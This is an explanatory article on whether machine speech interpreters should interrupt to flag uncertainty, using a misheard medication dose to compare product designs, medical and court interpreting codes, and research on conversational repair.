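# Should a machine interpreter interrupt to flag uncertainty mid-conversation?

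## What can a machine interpreter do when it is unsure?

A machine interpreter is a system that translates live speech between people in conversation. Telephone interpreting services sell one alongside their human staff, video-meeting software includes one, and anyone with a smartphone can use one. Like a human interpreter, the machine sometimes encounters speech that it cannot make out or that has no single right translation. Two people are waiting, so it cannot set the sentence aside and return to it later, as a translator of documents would.

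Suppose an English-speaking doctor in a noisy emergency room tells a Spanish-speaking mother how much medicine to give her son. A cart rattles past during the number, and the system cannot tell whether the doctor said "fifteen" or "fifty" milligrams, which is more than three times as much. Its confidence, meaning its own estimate of the chance that its output is right, is 60 percent for "fifteen" and 40 percent for "fifty". How far anyone can trust such estimates is a separate problem. The Spanish words, *quince* and *cincuenta*, sound nothing alike, so the mother will hear either number clearly, and nothing in the translation will show that the system was unsure. The doctor knows no Spanish and cannot catch a mistake.

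### Two modes and two designs

A consecutive interpreter speaks after the speaker has finished a turn, while a simultaneous interpreter speaks during the turn and so works from incomplete sentences. Fantinuoli (2026), in *Bridging the Usability Gap*, counts both as machine interpreting as long as the output serves a live exchange and nobody can edit it before use.

How easily an interpreter can ask a question depends on whether it works consecutively or simultaneously. A consecutive interpreter speaks after the doctor stops, so a question adds one short exchange. A simultaneous interpreter has to talk over someone to ask. *Toward Machine Interpreting* (Sperber, de Seyssel and colleagues, 2025), a review by Apple researchers of the literature on human interpreting, cites average lags of two to five seconds for human simultaneous interpreters. By the time an interpreter five seconds behind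 asks about a dose, the doctor may well be discussing side effects.

There are also two ways to build the machine. In the older design, one program turns the speech into text, another translates the text, and a third reads the translation aloud. Boostlingo, a company that supplies both human and machine interpreters, built the beta version of its product this way. The newer design is a single model that takes in speech and puts out speech. DeepL, a German translation company, released one such model, Aure v2, on November 26, 2026. *DeepL Unveils Aure v2, Its Fastest Voice AI Translator Yet* (Faisal, 2026) reports that its median delay is half that of the version DeepL had launched two weeks earlier.

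A chain of programs and a single model handle uncertainty differently. The speech recognizer at the start of a chain may consider both "fifteen" and "fifty", but if it passes on only the likelier one, the translation program gets "fifteen" with no sign of doubt. An engineer can still recover the discarded candidate at that handoff. A single model works from the original sound throughout, but it has no such handoff to inspect. A transcript of the source speech is of limited help because it may not match the translation. Google's developer guide *Live translation with Gemini Live API* says that trouble detecting the language should affect only the transcript and leave the translation accurate. If the transcript can be wrong while the translation is right, the reverse can presumably happen too, so a doctor who sees "fifteen" on the screen can't be sure that the mother heard *quince* (Spanish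 for "fifteen").

### Where the doubt comes from

Noise is the simplest cause of uncertainty, and asking the speaker to repeat what they said usually resolves it. Names and technical terms are harder. If a doctor prescribes a drug with a brand name that is new to the system, hearing the name again may not help, and someone may have to spell it or say what the drug is for. *Realtime translation*, OpenAI's guide to its live translator, lists names, numbers, dates, currency and phone numbers among the things developers should test before launch, which suggests that OpenAI expects trouble with them.

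Some words are ambiguous even when the system recognizes them correctly. In a hospital, "discharge" can mean a patient's release or the fluid from a wound, and Spanish has a different word for each. Waiting for the speaker to say more may not settle which meaning is right, but it can resolve other ambiguities. DeepL gives the example of a speaker who says "I found it" in a meeting with German captions. If the sentence ends there, the best translation is *Ich habe es gefunden*. But if the speaker is about to add "frustrating", only *Ich fand es* leaves room for the last word, so the system can wait a second before choosing. *Machine interpreting tools comparison* describes what looks like a more lasting ambiguity in a test of Google Meet's speech translation, which rendered a speaker's request for a "bonus" as a request for a "bond". The Spanish word *bono* can mean either.

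Uncertainty also arises when the target language requires information that the source leaves out. The English sentence "your cousin is outside" does not reveal whether the cousin is a man or a woman, but a Spanish translation has to use *primo* or *prima*. The English "you" does not show whether to address the mother formally. Better microphones don't help, because the speaker never gave the missing information. The interpreter can get it only from context or by asking. Guessing usually does little harm, and a system that asked every time would be unbearable.

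Last, the speaker may misspeak. Sperber and colleagues give the example of a visitor who says how exciting it is to be in Paris and then praises Aachen. If a doctor means "fifteen" but clearly says "fifty", a system can transcribe the wrong number with full confidence. A listener would need to know about the drug or the child's weight to suspect an error. According to Sperber and colleagues, human interpreters are advised to correct an obvious slip silently or to voice uncertainty without embarrassing the speaker, but the researchers wonder whether users would want silent correction from a machine.

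A speaker's doubt is different from the interpreter's, and the translation must preserve it. If a manager says that profits rose "I think 10 or 12 percent", a faithful translation is just as vague. This makes it harder for the interpreter to express its own doubt, because the listener has to be able to tell whose doubt it is.

### The possible responses

Seven responses are open to the machine in the emergency room, here in rough order of how much they disrupt the conversation.

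| Response | In the emergency room | What it costs |
|---|---|---|
| Speak the likeliest version | "Give him fifteen milligrams." | No time. If the confidence figures are right, the mother gets the wrong dose four times in ten. |
| Wait for more speech | The doctor adds, "so that's three of the five-milligram tablets", and the doubt is gone. | A few seconds, wasted if the doctor adds nothing useful. |
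| Hedge | "Give him about fifteen milligrams", or "Give him the medicine", with no number. | The mother may not notice that anything is wrong. |
| Mark the doubt on a screen | The caption shows "15?" in another color. | A glance, provided someone is looking. |
| Tell the listener | "The number was unclear. It was fifteen or fifty." | The mother's attention, and she must now ask the doctor. |
| Ask the speaker | "Did you say one-five or five-zero?" | One extra exchange, and perhaps the doctor's train of thought. |
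| Hand over to a human | A human interpreter joins the call. | The wait, and the human's fee. |

Hedging works badly when the interpreter can't tell whether a doctor said a dose was fifteen or fifty. "About fifteen" sounds as if the doctor were being vague, and it doesn't cover fifty. Fantinuoli gives "approximately" as an example of a hedge, but that would suit an estimate of crowd size much better than a dose. Leaving out the number is even worse, because the dose is what the doctor is trying to convey.

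A clarification request asks the speaker what they said or meant. The one in the table is also a targeted question, because it names the doubtful part, where "Please repeat that" would ask for the whole turn again. The wording matters because it can affect the answer. If the doctor says "fifteen" over the same noise, the system may still be unsure, but "one-five" would probably settle it. Handing over to a human does not resolve the doubt by itself, because the human who joins did not hear the number either and will have to ask for it.

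### What current systems lack

Human interpreters use most of this range. Sperber and colleagues, following a textbook by the conference interpreter Roderick Jones, describe an "error handling cascade". An interpreter who is unsure of a minor detail simplifies or generalizes. If important content is in doubt, the interpreter asks the speaker to clarify when the setting allows it, usually in consecutive mode, and otherwise admits the failure. If bad sound causes frequent failures, the interpreter warns the audience or even refuses to continue until someone fixes it. The choice therefore depends on how much the doubtful words matter as well as on how doubtful they are. The same degree of doubt could justify a question about a dose but not about the color of the waiting-room chairs.

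Sperber and colleagues argue that speech translation systems have very few actions to choose from. A multilingual system can select the language pair, and a voice detector can decide when to start and stop, but users must switch on most other controls themselves. They find plenty of research on estimating translation quality, and some on training language models to answer that they do not know, but little that applies either approach to speech translation. They believe existing techniques could produce many of the individual behaviors in the cascade, and that the biggest challenge may be choosing when to use each one.

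Fantinuoli, an interpreting researcher at the University of Mainz, writes that when input is doubtful, current systems typically voice the most probable output "regardless of communicative risk". The output is fluent and gives the listener no sign of uncertainty. Fantinuoli calls the wider pattern an "accuracy illusion" and illustrates it with a business meeting in which the system gets every figure and name right and may outscore a human on a measure of informativeness. Yet it runs two turns behind, cannot tell which proposal "this proposal" refers to, and obscures the cues that mark a decision as tentative. The participants start to interrupt and backtrack, and eventually fall back on English. Fantinuoli wants a system that detects signs of trouble, weighs the risk of error against the delay, and then decides whether to proceed, hedge, omit or ask. Fantinuoli considers the lack of any such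 mechanism a safety issue in medical and legal settings.

Both papers argue from the interpreting literature, and neither tests commercial systems. Sperber and colleagues also rely mainly on work about conferences and set aside dialogue interpreting, the kind used in the emergency room. If anything, this probably leads them to understate the case for asking, because a doctor at the bedside is easier to interrupt than a speaker at a podium. Fantinuoli does acknowledge that needs vary by setting, and that medical consultations may demand stronger error management than large conferences.

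### What products on sale in late 2026 do

The makers' documentation supports Fantinuoli's claim. OpenAI, Google, DeepL, Boostlingo and the large American interpreting company LanguageLine all offer live machine interpreting, but none documents a product that asks the speaker about a doubtful word without being prompted.

The two biggest AI companies designed their translators without a way to put a question to the speaker. *Advancing voice intelligence with new models in the API* (2026) presents the translator OpenAI launched in May 2026 as a model that keeps pace with the speaker. OpenAI's developer guide says the model streams translated audio and transcripts and takes no conversational turns. For a two-person call, a developer opens one session per direction, so one session takes in the doctor's voice and sends Spanish to the mother. That session has no channel back to the doctor, so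 the model can't use it to check the dose. The guide recommends showing users when the service is reconnecting, delayed or unavailable, but a confident mistranslation triggers none of these connection warnings.

Google's counterpart, Gemini 3.5 Live Translate, is available to the public through the Google Translate app. Google describes it as translating continuously, without waiting for turns, and as accepting no tools or instructions, so a developer cannot simply tell it to check numbers. Google Cloud's *Gemini 3.5 Live Translate* lists settings for the target language, the handling of speech already in that language, and transcripts of the input and output, but none for confidence. In its launch announcement, *Fluid, natural voice translation with Gemini 3.5 Live Translate*, Google promised that the model is robust enough for applications to cope with loud, unpredictable places, but Google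 Cloud warns developers that strong background chatter or overlapping speakers can make the translation ambiguous, and the mother has no way to know whether this has happened to hers.

DeepL describes waiting just long enough, choosing flexible wording, and revising captions when later words change the meaning. It calls such revisions "flicker" and tries to keep them rare. Revision works for captions, but a system can't correct a number it has already spoken without listeners noticing.

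Companies that also employ human interpreters are more open about this gap. Boostlingo's user guide, *Working With AI Interpreting*, says that current AI systems do not flag confusion or ask for clarification unprompted. It advises users to restate anything that draws an odd reply and to have the other person repeat back critical information. Repeating back would catch the wrong dose, because if the mother heard *cincuenta* and repeated it, the doctor would hear "fifty" and object. But someone has to remember to do this every time, and the machine doesn't indicate which sentences it was unsure about.

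The most common safeguard is handing the conversation over to a human interpreter. LanguageLine lets callers reach one by pressing 0 or asking. It says its system can also escalate automatically, but does not explain what triggers this. Boostlingo's product chief claimed that the beta system "knows when AI is enough", but the company's *AI Interpreting, Proven Accuracy* describes a switch that the user makes with one tap.

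A few features come closer to confirming what was said. Boostlingo mentions that more sophisticated tools, which it does not name, are beginning to verify that they captured key numbers or terms correctly. TTG Translates, an interpreting agency, announces in *AI interpreting* that its system will intervene when speakers overlap, with release due later in 2026. TangoSpeak's *Medical Translation for iPhone & iPad* advertises an automatic check that flags any mismatch in dose between the source and the translation for the clinician to review. That check would catch "fifteen" translated as *cincuenta* (fifty). It would presumably miss the error in the emergency room, where the system mishears "fifteen" as "fifty" and then translates "fifty" correctly.

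Machines that can hold a conversation already exist. OpenAI refers developers who need an assistant that answers questions and manages a dialogue to a different voice model, gpt-realtime-2.1. A developer could instruct that model to interpret and to ask about doses it is unsure of, but would first have to write an interruption policy, a rule for when the interpreter should guess, hedge, warn or ask.

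## What do interpreters' professional rules say about stopping to ask?

Human interpreters in hospitals and courtrooms are supposed to ask when they do not understand something. Professional associations publish the rules for hospitals, and state court systems publish them for courtrooms. The rules differ on whom to ask, how to announce the question and how much disruption is acceptable. Conference interpreters usually cannot stop the speaker, so they use other tactics.

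### In the clinic

The main national rules for medical interpreters in the United States come from the National Council on Interpreting in Health Care (NCIHC), a professional association. Its *National Standards of Practice for Interpreters in Health Care* (2005) contains 32 standards. Under one of them, an interpreter who needs clarification should tell all parties "I, the interpreter, did not understand" and then ask for an explanation. In the emergency room example with the misheard dose, the interpreter would tell the mother this in Spanish and the doctor in English, then ask the doctor to repeat the number.

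The announcement matters because neither person can follow the other's language. If the interpreter and the doctor spoke English for ten seconds without announcing why, the mother might think that they were keeping something from her, or that the doctor was unsure of the dose. The doctor might think the question came from the mother. NCIHC lists this standard under accuracy, and says the aim of the accuracy standards is to let everyone know "precisely what each speaker has said".

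Under the same document, interpreters who meet an unfamiliar technical term should get an explanation before going on. They must not add, omit or substitute anything, which rules out most hedges. They also must not replace a medical term with a simpler one to help the patient, but they may ask the doctor to rephrase it.

*Ethical Principles for Healthcare Interpreters*, from the California Healthcare Interpreting Association (CHIA), tells interpreters to explain before a session that they may need to step in for clarification. A doctor who has heard this is less likely to take a later question as a sign that something has gone wrong. During the session, interpreters are to step in when they don't understand a term or message, and to make clear who is speaking.

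In a passage that an interpreting agency reprints after its own *Notes for Consecutive Interpreting*, CHIA also says that interpreters should preferably wait for the patient or doctor to ask for help with a word before interrupting, unless communication is seriously impaired. Waiting makes sense when the patient is confused, because the patient can speak up, but much less sense when the interpreter has misheard, because nobody else in the room knows there is a problem. CHIA's wording doesn't clearly separate the two cases, but its instruction to step in when the interpreter does not understand doesn't include the advice to wait.

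A third set of rules, the *Medical Interpreting Standards of Practice* of what is now the International Medical Interpreters Association (IMIA), requires interpreters to understand a message fully before they convert it, and to manage the flow of talk so that important information does not get lost. It rejects the idea of the interpreter as a "black box converter" who only turns one language into another. IMIA adds that interpreters who are very fluent and know the subject well will not need to ask for much clarification. That is surely true, but it also means that an interpreter who asks often may look weak.

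### A revision that relies on judgment

NCIHC is rewriting its rules. According to its *Code of Ethics Feedback Survey*, it began in 2024 by collecting the views of interpreters, their trainers and managers, clinicians, patients and families. It does not seem to have adopted the new code yet. The text is still titled *National Code of Ethics for Interpreters in Health Care (Revision Draft)*, with a note that feedback will shape the final version. NCIHC (2026) scheduled a session on the revised code for its September congress, and in early December its front page did not mention an adoption.

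The draft has a separate standard for clarification. Interpreters should ask when a word is unfamiliar or its meaning in context is unclear. NCIHC's *Prompts and Examples*, which accompany the draft, suggest that interpreters ask themselves whether they are fully confident that they understood, and whether a quick clarification would help. The examples include asking someone to repeat words the interpreter did not hear clearly and asking a doctor to spell a drug's name.

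In one longer scenario, a doctor meeting with a dying patient's family says "comfort measures only" without elaborating. This could mean stopping treatment aimed at a cure, starting hospice care, or treating only the pain. The interpreter asks which, although the moment is painful for everyone. A speech recognizer would probably transcribe those three words perfectly and report high confidence. The doubt is about what the doctor means, so a system that checked only for noise would miss it.

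The draft also changes the advice on mistakes. In 2005 NCIHC wanted interpreters to correct an error as soon as possible. Now it wants them to consider how much the error matters to the purpose of the meeting and whether this is the right time to correct it. NCIHC's *Supplements*, another version of the guidance, has them weigh the effect of the error against the disruption of the conversation, and consider whether the two parties could clear up a misunderstanding themselves if the interpreter carried on.

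NCIHC's *Introduction to the Revised Code* explains the change. The profession has decades more experience than it had in 2005, works remotely much more often, and wants guidance that adapts to the situation. The introduction therefore favors judging an action by its likely results over following fixed rules. It also states that the code is not a decision-making procedure and that interpreters will need to bring their own. This may be an improvement for experienced interpreters, but it gives a developer who wants to program an interruption policy only a sensible list of things to consider, with no indication of how much disruption a given risk of error would justify.

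### In court

Court rules are stricter because judges and jurors who don't know the witness's language rely entirely on the interpreter's English. Washington Courts' *Standards of Practice and Ethics for Washington State Judiciary Interpreters* (2021) require an interpreter who missed or forgot something to ask for a repetition, and not to guess, bluff or leave out the unclear part.

An interpreter who needs to stop and ask speaks to the judge, not the lawyer, to stay out of the dispute between the two sides. The interpreter also uses the third person, as in "the interpreter needs to request a repetition". In normal interpreting "I" means the witness, so "I didn't hear" could be taken as the witness's words. People who have to repeat themselves tend to explain instead, so the interpreter instructs the witness to repeat exactly the same words. If only one word is in doubt, the interpreter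 asks about that word, for example whether a lawyer said "did" or "did not". For an unfamiliar word, the interpreter tells the judge that they need a dictionary, and asks the speaker only if the dictionary does not help. An interpreter working in a team can also consult a colleague.

Under Washington Courts' guidance, an interpreter also asks about an ambiguous word only when the target language forces a choice that the context does not settle. The English word "nurse" can mean a man or a woman, but Russian requires a choice, so the interpreter has to ask. The same is true when the speaker's language has a single word for "foot" and "leg" and the target language has two. If the target language can keep the ambiguity, the interpreter should keep it. "Where did the car hit you?" may refer to a place on the road or a part of the body, and the lawyer may have left it open on purpose.

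In a Washington courtroom, a machine that was unsure of a word would break the rules if, instead of asking, it offered both possibilities or added "I think" or "probably". An interpreter who renders a single word as "eyeglasses or spectacles" may lead jurors to think that the witness hesitated between the two, and jurors would also take an added "I think" or "probably" as the witness's own doubt. An interpreter who is unsure whether a witness said fifteen or fifty therefore has to ask rather than say "fifteen or fifty".

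Some kinds of confusion are not the interpreter's to resolve. If a lawyer asks "Isn't it true that you didn't know him?" and the witness answers "No", the witness's meaning is unclear. The interpreter translates the "No" and leaves the lawyers to clarify it. A court interpreter also must not correct a speaker's mistake, even if listeners may blame the interpreter. If the emergency-room doctor clearly said "fifty" and meant "fifteen", an interpreter following these rules would say *cincuenta*. Medical interpreters have more freedom. Under the 2005 standards, they may speak out to protect someone from serious harm, for example when a doctor has overlooked a life-threatening allergy. In an example from NCIHC's recent guidance, an interpreter who wonders about a prescription for two blood thinners asks the doctor whether the combination is safe, and interprets the question for the patient.

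Under the Supreme Court of Nevada's *Code of Professional Responsibility*, interpreters must be "as unobtrusive as possible" and should not start a conversation of their own unless accuracy requires it. The commentary lists several occasions when it does, including when interpreters cannot understand or express a word, need a speaker to slow down, or need to correct their own error. Interpreters need the court's permission to explain a translation problem, and they must tell the court immediately if they have any reservation about being able to do the job.

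Washington Courts advise against interpreting a recording on the spot, because of problems such as poor sound, overlapping speech and background noise. If a judge orders it anyway, the interpreter complies but states for the record that they cannot guarantee accuracy, a warning that covers the whole rendering rather than one doubtful word.

### In the conference booth

A simultaneous interpreter in a soundproof conference booth has no practical way to stop a lecture to ask about one missed number. *Basic Concepts and Models for Interpreter and Translator Training*, a textbook first published in 1995 by the conference interpreter and researcher Daniel Gile, describes what interpreters do instead.

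Some of the tactics aim to recover what was lost. The interpreter can wait a moment for the next words to clear things up, work out the meaning from context, look at the speaker's slides, or turn to the colleague in the booth, who may have written the number down. If this fails, the interpreter can use a more general term, imitate the sound of an unfamiliar name, refer the audience to a document, or omit the item. The interpreter can also tell the audience about the problem, for example by mentioning a figure that "the interpreter did not catch". Listeners who need the figure then know to look for it or ask the speaker later.

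Gile sees drawbacks to this last tactic. The announcement takes time and leaves the interpreter less attention for the next sentence, so one missed figure can lead to a second. It also draws attention to the interpreter's difficulty and may make the audience trust the rest of the interpretation less. Leaving the figure out has no downside for the interpreter unless somebody notices. Gile counts self-protection among the motives that influence interpreters' choices, and here it conflicts with the listener's interest.

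A warning would probably take less attention from a machine than from a human interpreter, because the machine can go on processing speech while it talks. But a four-second warning still puts it four seconds further behind. If it catches up by talking faster, the listener has to absorb the next sentence at higher speed.

### Accuracy against flow

Some people who train interpreters do not want them to stop and ask. *Notes for Consecutive Interpreting*, the agency's one-page list of 22 rules, begins with "Do not interrupt the speaker". Under Rule 11, interpreters who do not know how to translate a word or expression should make their "best educated guess". Other rules require them to speak confidently and sound self-assured.

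The conflict between rule 20 and the professional codes is limited, because rule 20 allows interpreters to ask for a repetition when they did not hear a word. Under the rule, interpreters who heard the word but cannot translate it should guess, which Washington Courts prohibit. A wrong guess gives listeners a fluent, confident error, which is what Fantinuoli objects to in machines.

The agency has understandable reasons. A question can break a speaker's train of thought, and it lengthens an appointment that a clinic may have planned to the minute. It also brings the interpreter into a conversation between two other people. NCIHC shares this concern, and in its draft it prompts interpreters to consider whether they are supporting the conversation without joining it, and how their interventions affect the flow of speech.

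Interpreters may also hesitate to ask because a question can look like an admission of incompetence, particularly to a client who is paying for fluency. Washington Courts apparently expect this worry, because they assure interpreters that stopping to use a dictionary is professional and should give the parties more confidence in them. That is plausible for one or two questions in a hearing, but less plausible for twenty.

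In court, the effect on the witness is another concern, because small changes in wording can influence what people believe. Washington Courts cite a 1974 experiment by the psychologists Elizabeth Loftus and John Palmer. People gave higher speed estimates when asked how fast two cars were going when they "smashed" into each other than when the question used a milder verb. The linguist Susan Berk-Seligson tested interpreted testimony more directly in *The Bilingual Courtroom* (1990). Mock jurors heard the same Spanish testimony with English interpretations that either kept or dropped the witness's polite forms. They rated the witness as more competent and trustworthy when the interpreter kept them.

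The two experiments make it reasonable to worry that an interpreter's questions harm a witness, but they do not establish it, because neither varied the number of interruptions. Jurors who judge a witness by the interpreter's courtesies could also be influenced by the interpreter's pauses, and a witness who must repeat an answer three times may seem evasive. Berk-Seligson, who also observed and recorded real hearings, noted that requests for clarification are among the moments when a normally almost invisible interpreter draws the court's attention. The rule that interpreters must speak in their own name presumably limits the harm, because jurors then know that the interpreter had the problem.

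### Do the rules carry over to a machine?

One argument for holding a machine to the same rules is that the listener may not be able to tell when it has guessed. An English-speaking mother who missed the dose would say "Sorry, how much?", but a Spanish-speaking mother who hears a clear *cincuenta* from an interpreter that guessed has no reason to ask. Washington and Nevada both describe the interpreter's duty as putting people who do not speak English on an equal footing with those who do, and a silent guess fails that duty. IMIA points out that the interpreter is often the only one present who understands both languages, and so holds great power over the conversation. All of this applies equally when the interpreter is a program, because the mother still needs the right number for her son.

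The main objection is that a duty to ask when in doubt is useful only if the interpreter can tell when it should be in doubt. In *Ethical Risks and Structural Implications of AI-Mediated Medical Interpreting*, a viewpoint article in a medical journal, Lopez Vera (2026) argues that AI translation models lack this ability. Like Fantinuoli, Lopez Vera warns that the output sounds confident whether or not the translation is right. The article imagines a patient who describes tightness in the chest with an idiom. A trained interpreter would ask what the patient meant, but the machine translates the idiom literally as "discomfort" when "pressure" would be closer, and the doctor decides that the symptom can wait.

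The example is invented, and experiments would have to show how well machines can detect their own errors. If Lopez Vera is right, though, the rules would still apply to machines but would help less. A machine that asks only about numbers obscured by noise would ask about the dose but not the chest pain. It could even do harm if a doctor who has heard it ask twice assumes it understood everything else. People can reasonably assume this of a careful human interpreter, whose silence usually means the words made sense.

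The rules also set no usable threshold for when a machine should ask. Washington Courts tell interpreters to ask if there is "any doubt" about which meaning a speaker intended. People can follow this instruction because they do not notice doubt about most of what they hear. A speech recognizer typically assigns some probability to alternatives for every word, so a machine that followed the rule literally would have to ask about every word. Developers would have to set a threshold of doubt and vary it with how much the words matter, which the human interpreters for whom the codes were written can judge without help.

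Accountability is a third problem. Court interpreters in Washington swear an oath to interpret accurately, and Nevada can remove interpreters who violate its code from its list. NCIHC expects medical interpreters to answer for their own errors. A program can't take an oath or lose its livelihood. Lopez Vera writes that AI systems have no built-in way to answer for a breach of confidentiality, and assigns the responsibility to the health systems that buy them, the vendors and the regulators. Responsibility for interruptions could be divided the same way. A hospital could require a vendor to keep a record of every doubtful word and how the system handled it, which would be more complete than a human interpreter's memory. A lack of accountability is a poor argument for letting a machine guess, because people have more reason to want to know about a wrong guess if nobody answers for it.

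Machines also have fewer cues than an interpreter in the room, who can see the doctor hold up the pill bottle or the mother frown. NCIHC notes that human telephone interpreters have no visual information, but it does not excuse them from asking. It expects remote interpreters to request better placement of the equipment when they can't hear or see well, and to manage the conversation by speaking up. A machine interpreter on a phone could do the same, such as by asking the doctor to move closer before the dose comes up.

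A machine has some options that the codes don't address. It may have a screen, where it can mark a number as uncertain without interrupting anyone. That could meet the transparency requirement for people who are looking at the screen and can read it, though a frightened mother holding a child may not be looking. The machine could also ask its questions in a different voice from the one it uses for translations, so that listeners can tell them apart. And it can look up a word in a fraction of a second, which avoids many of the pauses a human interpreter would need to consult a dictionary or ask the speaker. Its remaining questions would mostly be about things no dictionary contains, such as a number it couldn't hear over the noise of a cart or what a doctor meant by "comfort measures".

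The basic duties seem to apply to a machine interpreter too. It should not present a guess as the speaker's words, and it should ask the person who knows and make clear who is asking. But the advice on when a problem is big enough to mention does not carry over, because it depends on a judgment that interpreters are expected to have already and that the codes never explain.

### Official rules on machine interpreting

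The professional codes mostly treat AI as something that human interpreters use or encounter. NCIHC's draft requires note-taking tools, including AI tools, to comply with the federal privacy law for health data. Its supplementary guidance encourages interpreters to learn about the AI that clinicians use. NCIHC's September congress, however, included a session on holding AI vendors accountable.

American health regulators went further in 2024. A rule under Section 1557 of the Affordable Care Act, which bans discrimination in health programs that receive federal money, required a qualified human translator to review machine translation when the text is critical to a patient's rights or care, when accuracy is essential, or when the source contains complex or technical language. This works for a discharge sheet, which someone can check before the patient gets it. It is hard to apply to live speech,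 because a person who checked every sentence before the mother heard it would in effect be the interpreter.

The same rule defined a qualified interpreter partly as one who follows generally accepted principles of interpreter ethics, including confidentiality, and left the other principles to the profession. This gives the professional codes, and arguably the duty to ask, some indirect legal weight. But the rule did not specify when a machine should stop a conversation.

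Courts have dealt with machine interpreting after the fact, by deciding whether to allow the resulting evidence. *The Scariest AI Interpreting and Translation True Stories* (rpstranslations, 2026), a professional interpreter's blog post, mentions a case in which evidence was lost because a machine failed to convey a police officer's question. In *United States v. Cruz-Zamora* (2018), a well-known ruling of this kind, a Kansas state trooper had used Google Translate to ask a Spanish-speaking driver for permission to search a car, and found drugs. The Spanish version of the question could mean "Can I find the car?" The judge was not convinced that the driver had understood and agreed, and excluded the drugs as evidence. A human interpreter who saw the driver's confusion could have stopped to ask whether the question was clear, but the trooper's software went on to translate the next sentence.

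## How do people ask for repair in conversation?

Friends and relatives often stop each other to ask "Who?" or "What?" Researchers who study recorded talk call this repair, a term that covers anything people do to fix a problem of speaking, hearing or understanding. Their recordings show how people word such questions and when they let a doubt pass, both of which the interpreters' codes leave to judgment.

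### Who signals the problem and who fixes it

*The Preference for Self-Correction in the Organization of Repair in Conversation* (Schegloff, Jefferson and Sacks, 1977) gives the standard account. Drawing on a large collection of taped conversations, it separates signaling a problem from fixing it. The speaker or someone else can do either. A doctor who says "fifty, no, fifteen" does both. If a mother who shares the doctor's language asks "How much?" and the doctor repeats the dose, she signals the problem and the doctor fixes it. A doctor can also signal a problem by struggling to recall a drug's name, which a nurse may then supply. A nurse who says "You mean fifteen" both signals the problem and fixes it.

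Speakers fix most of their own problems, usually before they finish the turn. Listeners who step in nearly always do so in the next turn and seldom cut the speaker off. They often wait a moment after the speaker stops, which gives the speaker another chance to fix the problem. They tend to point out the problem and let the speaker fix it, even if they know the answer. In one recording, Ken refers to a waitress as a waiter. His friend Al says only "Wait-er?", and Ken replies "Waitress, sorry."

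People rarely correct each other outright, and they usually soften a correction into a guess, such as "You mean narrow?" Schegloff and colleagues explain that a listener who understood well enough to correct the speaker also understood well enough to reply, and so normally just replies. They call the whole pattern a preference for self-correction, using "preference" to mean a regularity in how conversation is organized, regardless of how the people involved feel about it.

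A consecutive machine interpreter can wait as listeners do, with almost no downside. If it lets the doctor finish and then pauses briefly, the doctor may repeat or correct the dose unprompted. It can also let the doctor make any correction, as the court rules require. But an interpreter can't rely on partial understanding the way a listener can. A mother who caught most of a sentence can say "OK, thanks" and move on, while the interpreter must then say the whole sentence in Spanish, including the dose.

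### How often people ask, and how precisely

*Universal Principles in the Repair of Communication Problems* (Dingemanse, Roberts and colleagues, 2015) tests whether the pattern holds outside English. It draws on 48.5 hours of filmed informal conversation between relatives and friends in 12 languages from eight language families, including Mandarin, Siwu (spoken in Ghana) and Argentine Sign Language. Listeners signaled a problem 2,053 times, or about once every 1.4 minutes.

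At that rate, a ten-minute chat contains about seven requests for repair. Dinner conversation differs from a medical consultation, and an interpreter's question also takes up a third person's time. Still, requests for repair are so common that it is hard to argue a machine would spoil a consultation merely by asking once or twice.

The same three kinds of request made up about 92 percent of cases across the languages. An open request, such as "Huh?", does not indicate what the problem is. A restricted request, such as "Who?", asks about one part of what the speaker said. A restricted offer, such as "She had a boy?", offers a guess for the speaker to confirm. People generally chose the most specific kind they could. The estimated chance that a request would be open was 39 percent in ordinary conditions, but 78 percent when noise had covered the speaker's words. If a first request failed, the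 chance that the next one would be open fell to 20 percent or less.

A specific request takes the asker more effort but saves the speaker some. "Huh?" is short, but the speaker then has to repeat everything, whereas a longer guess at what was said may need only a "yeah" in reply. Dingemanse and colleagues found that the request and answer together were, on average, about as long as the original utterance. That length is a reasonable target for a machine interpreter, although it doesn't include the time needed to tell the other person what is going on.

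Noise probably affects a machine differently. A person who says "Huh?" after a cart rattles past may have missed the whole sentence. The system in the emergency room has kept the rest of the sentence and narrowed the number to two candidates, so it can ask a precise question where a person might have needed an open one.

### Enough understanding for the purpose

People don't try to resolve every doubt. *Grounding in Communication*, by the psychologists Clark and Brennan (1991), offers an explanation. Grounding is their term for how people in a conversation establish that they have understood each other. Speakers look for positive signs of understanding, such as a nod, an "uh huh", a reply that fits, or continued attention, rather than proof. They want understanding "to a criterion sufficient for current purposes", and they try to reach it with as little combined effort as possible.

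People look for stronger evidence that they have been understood when exact words matter. In a study of British calls to directory enquiries that Clark and Brennan cite, customers repeated the number back more than 70 percent of the time. People also break long numbers into chunks and spell out names. One of Clark and Brennan's examples closely resembles the fifteen/fifty problem. A man gives his address as "forty-nine Skipton Place", and the listener repeats "Forty-one". He answers "Nine, nine", and the listener corrects it to forty-nine. Repeating the number exposed the error, and the man had to correct only one digit.

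Grounding fails when an interpreter guesses wrong. The mother nods because she understood the number she heard, and the doctor takes the nod to mean that she has the right dose, an inference that would be reasonable in ordinary conversation.

People can also disagree about how much checking is enough. Clark and Brennan imagine a father who explains a game to a five-year-old and keeps testing the boy long after the boy thinks he has understood. A doctor who believes the dose was clear may find the interpreter's question unnecessary too, which is a reason to keep it short.

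### Six ways to ask about one sentence

Suppose the doctor's full sentence is "Give him fifteen milligrams of prednisolone before discharge." Prednisolone is a steroid. The number, the drug name and the word "discharge" could each cause trouble, and each would need a different question.

| Form | Question to the doctor | When it suits | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open | "Sorry, what?" | Most of the sentence is lost. | The doctor repeats everything, perhaps over the same noise. |
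| Repeat with a gap | "Give him how many milligrams?" | The system is sure of the surrounding words. | The doctor says "fifteen" again, just as unclearly. |
| Confirm | "Did you say fifteen?" | One candidate is much likelier than the rest. | A "no" leaves the number unknown. |
| Choose | "One-five or five-zero?" | Two candidates remain. | The doctor said neither. |
| Spell | "How do you spell the drug?" | The name is new to the system. | Spelling a long phrase is tedious, and spelling an ordinary word seems odd. |
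| Rephrase | "Is there another way to say 'discharge'?" | The system heard an ordinary word but can't settle its meaning. | A proper name has no synonym. |

Confirming is also less reliable when the possible words sound alike. If a doctor says "fifty" and the machine asks "fifteen?", the doctor might hear "fifty?" over the noise and say yes, so the wrong number would seem to have been confirmed.

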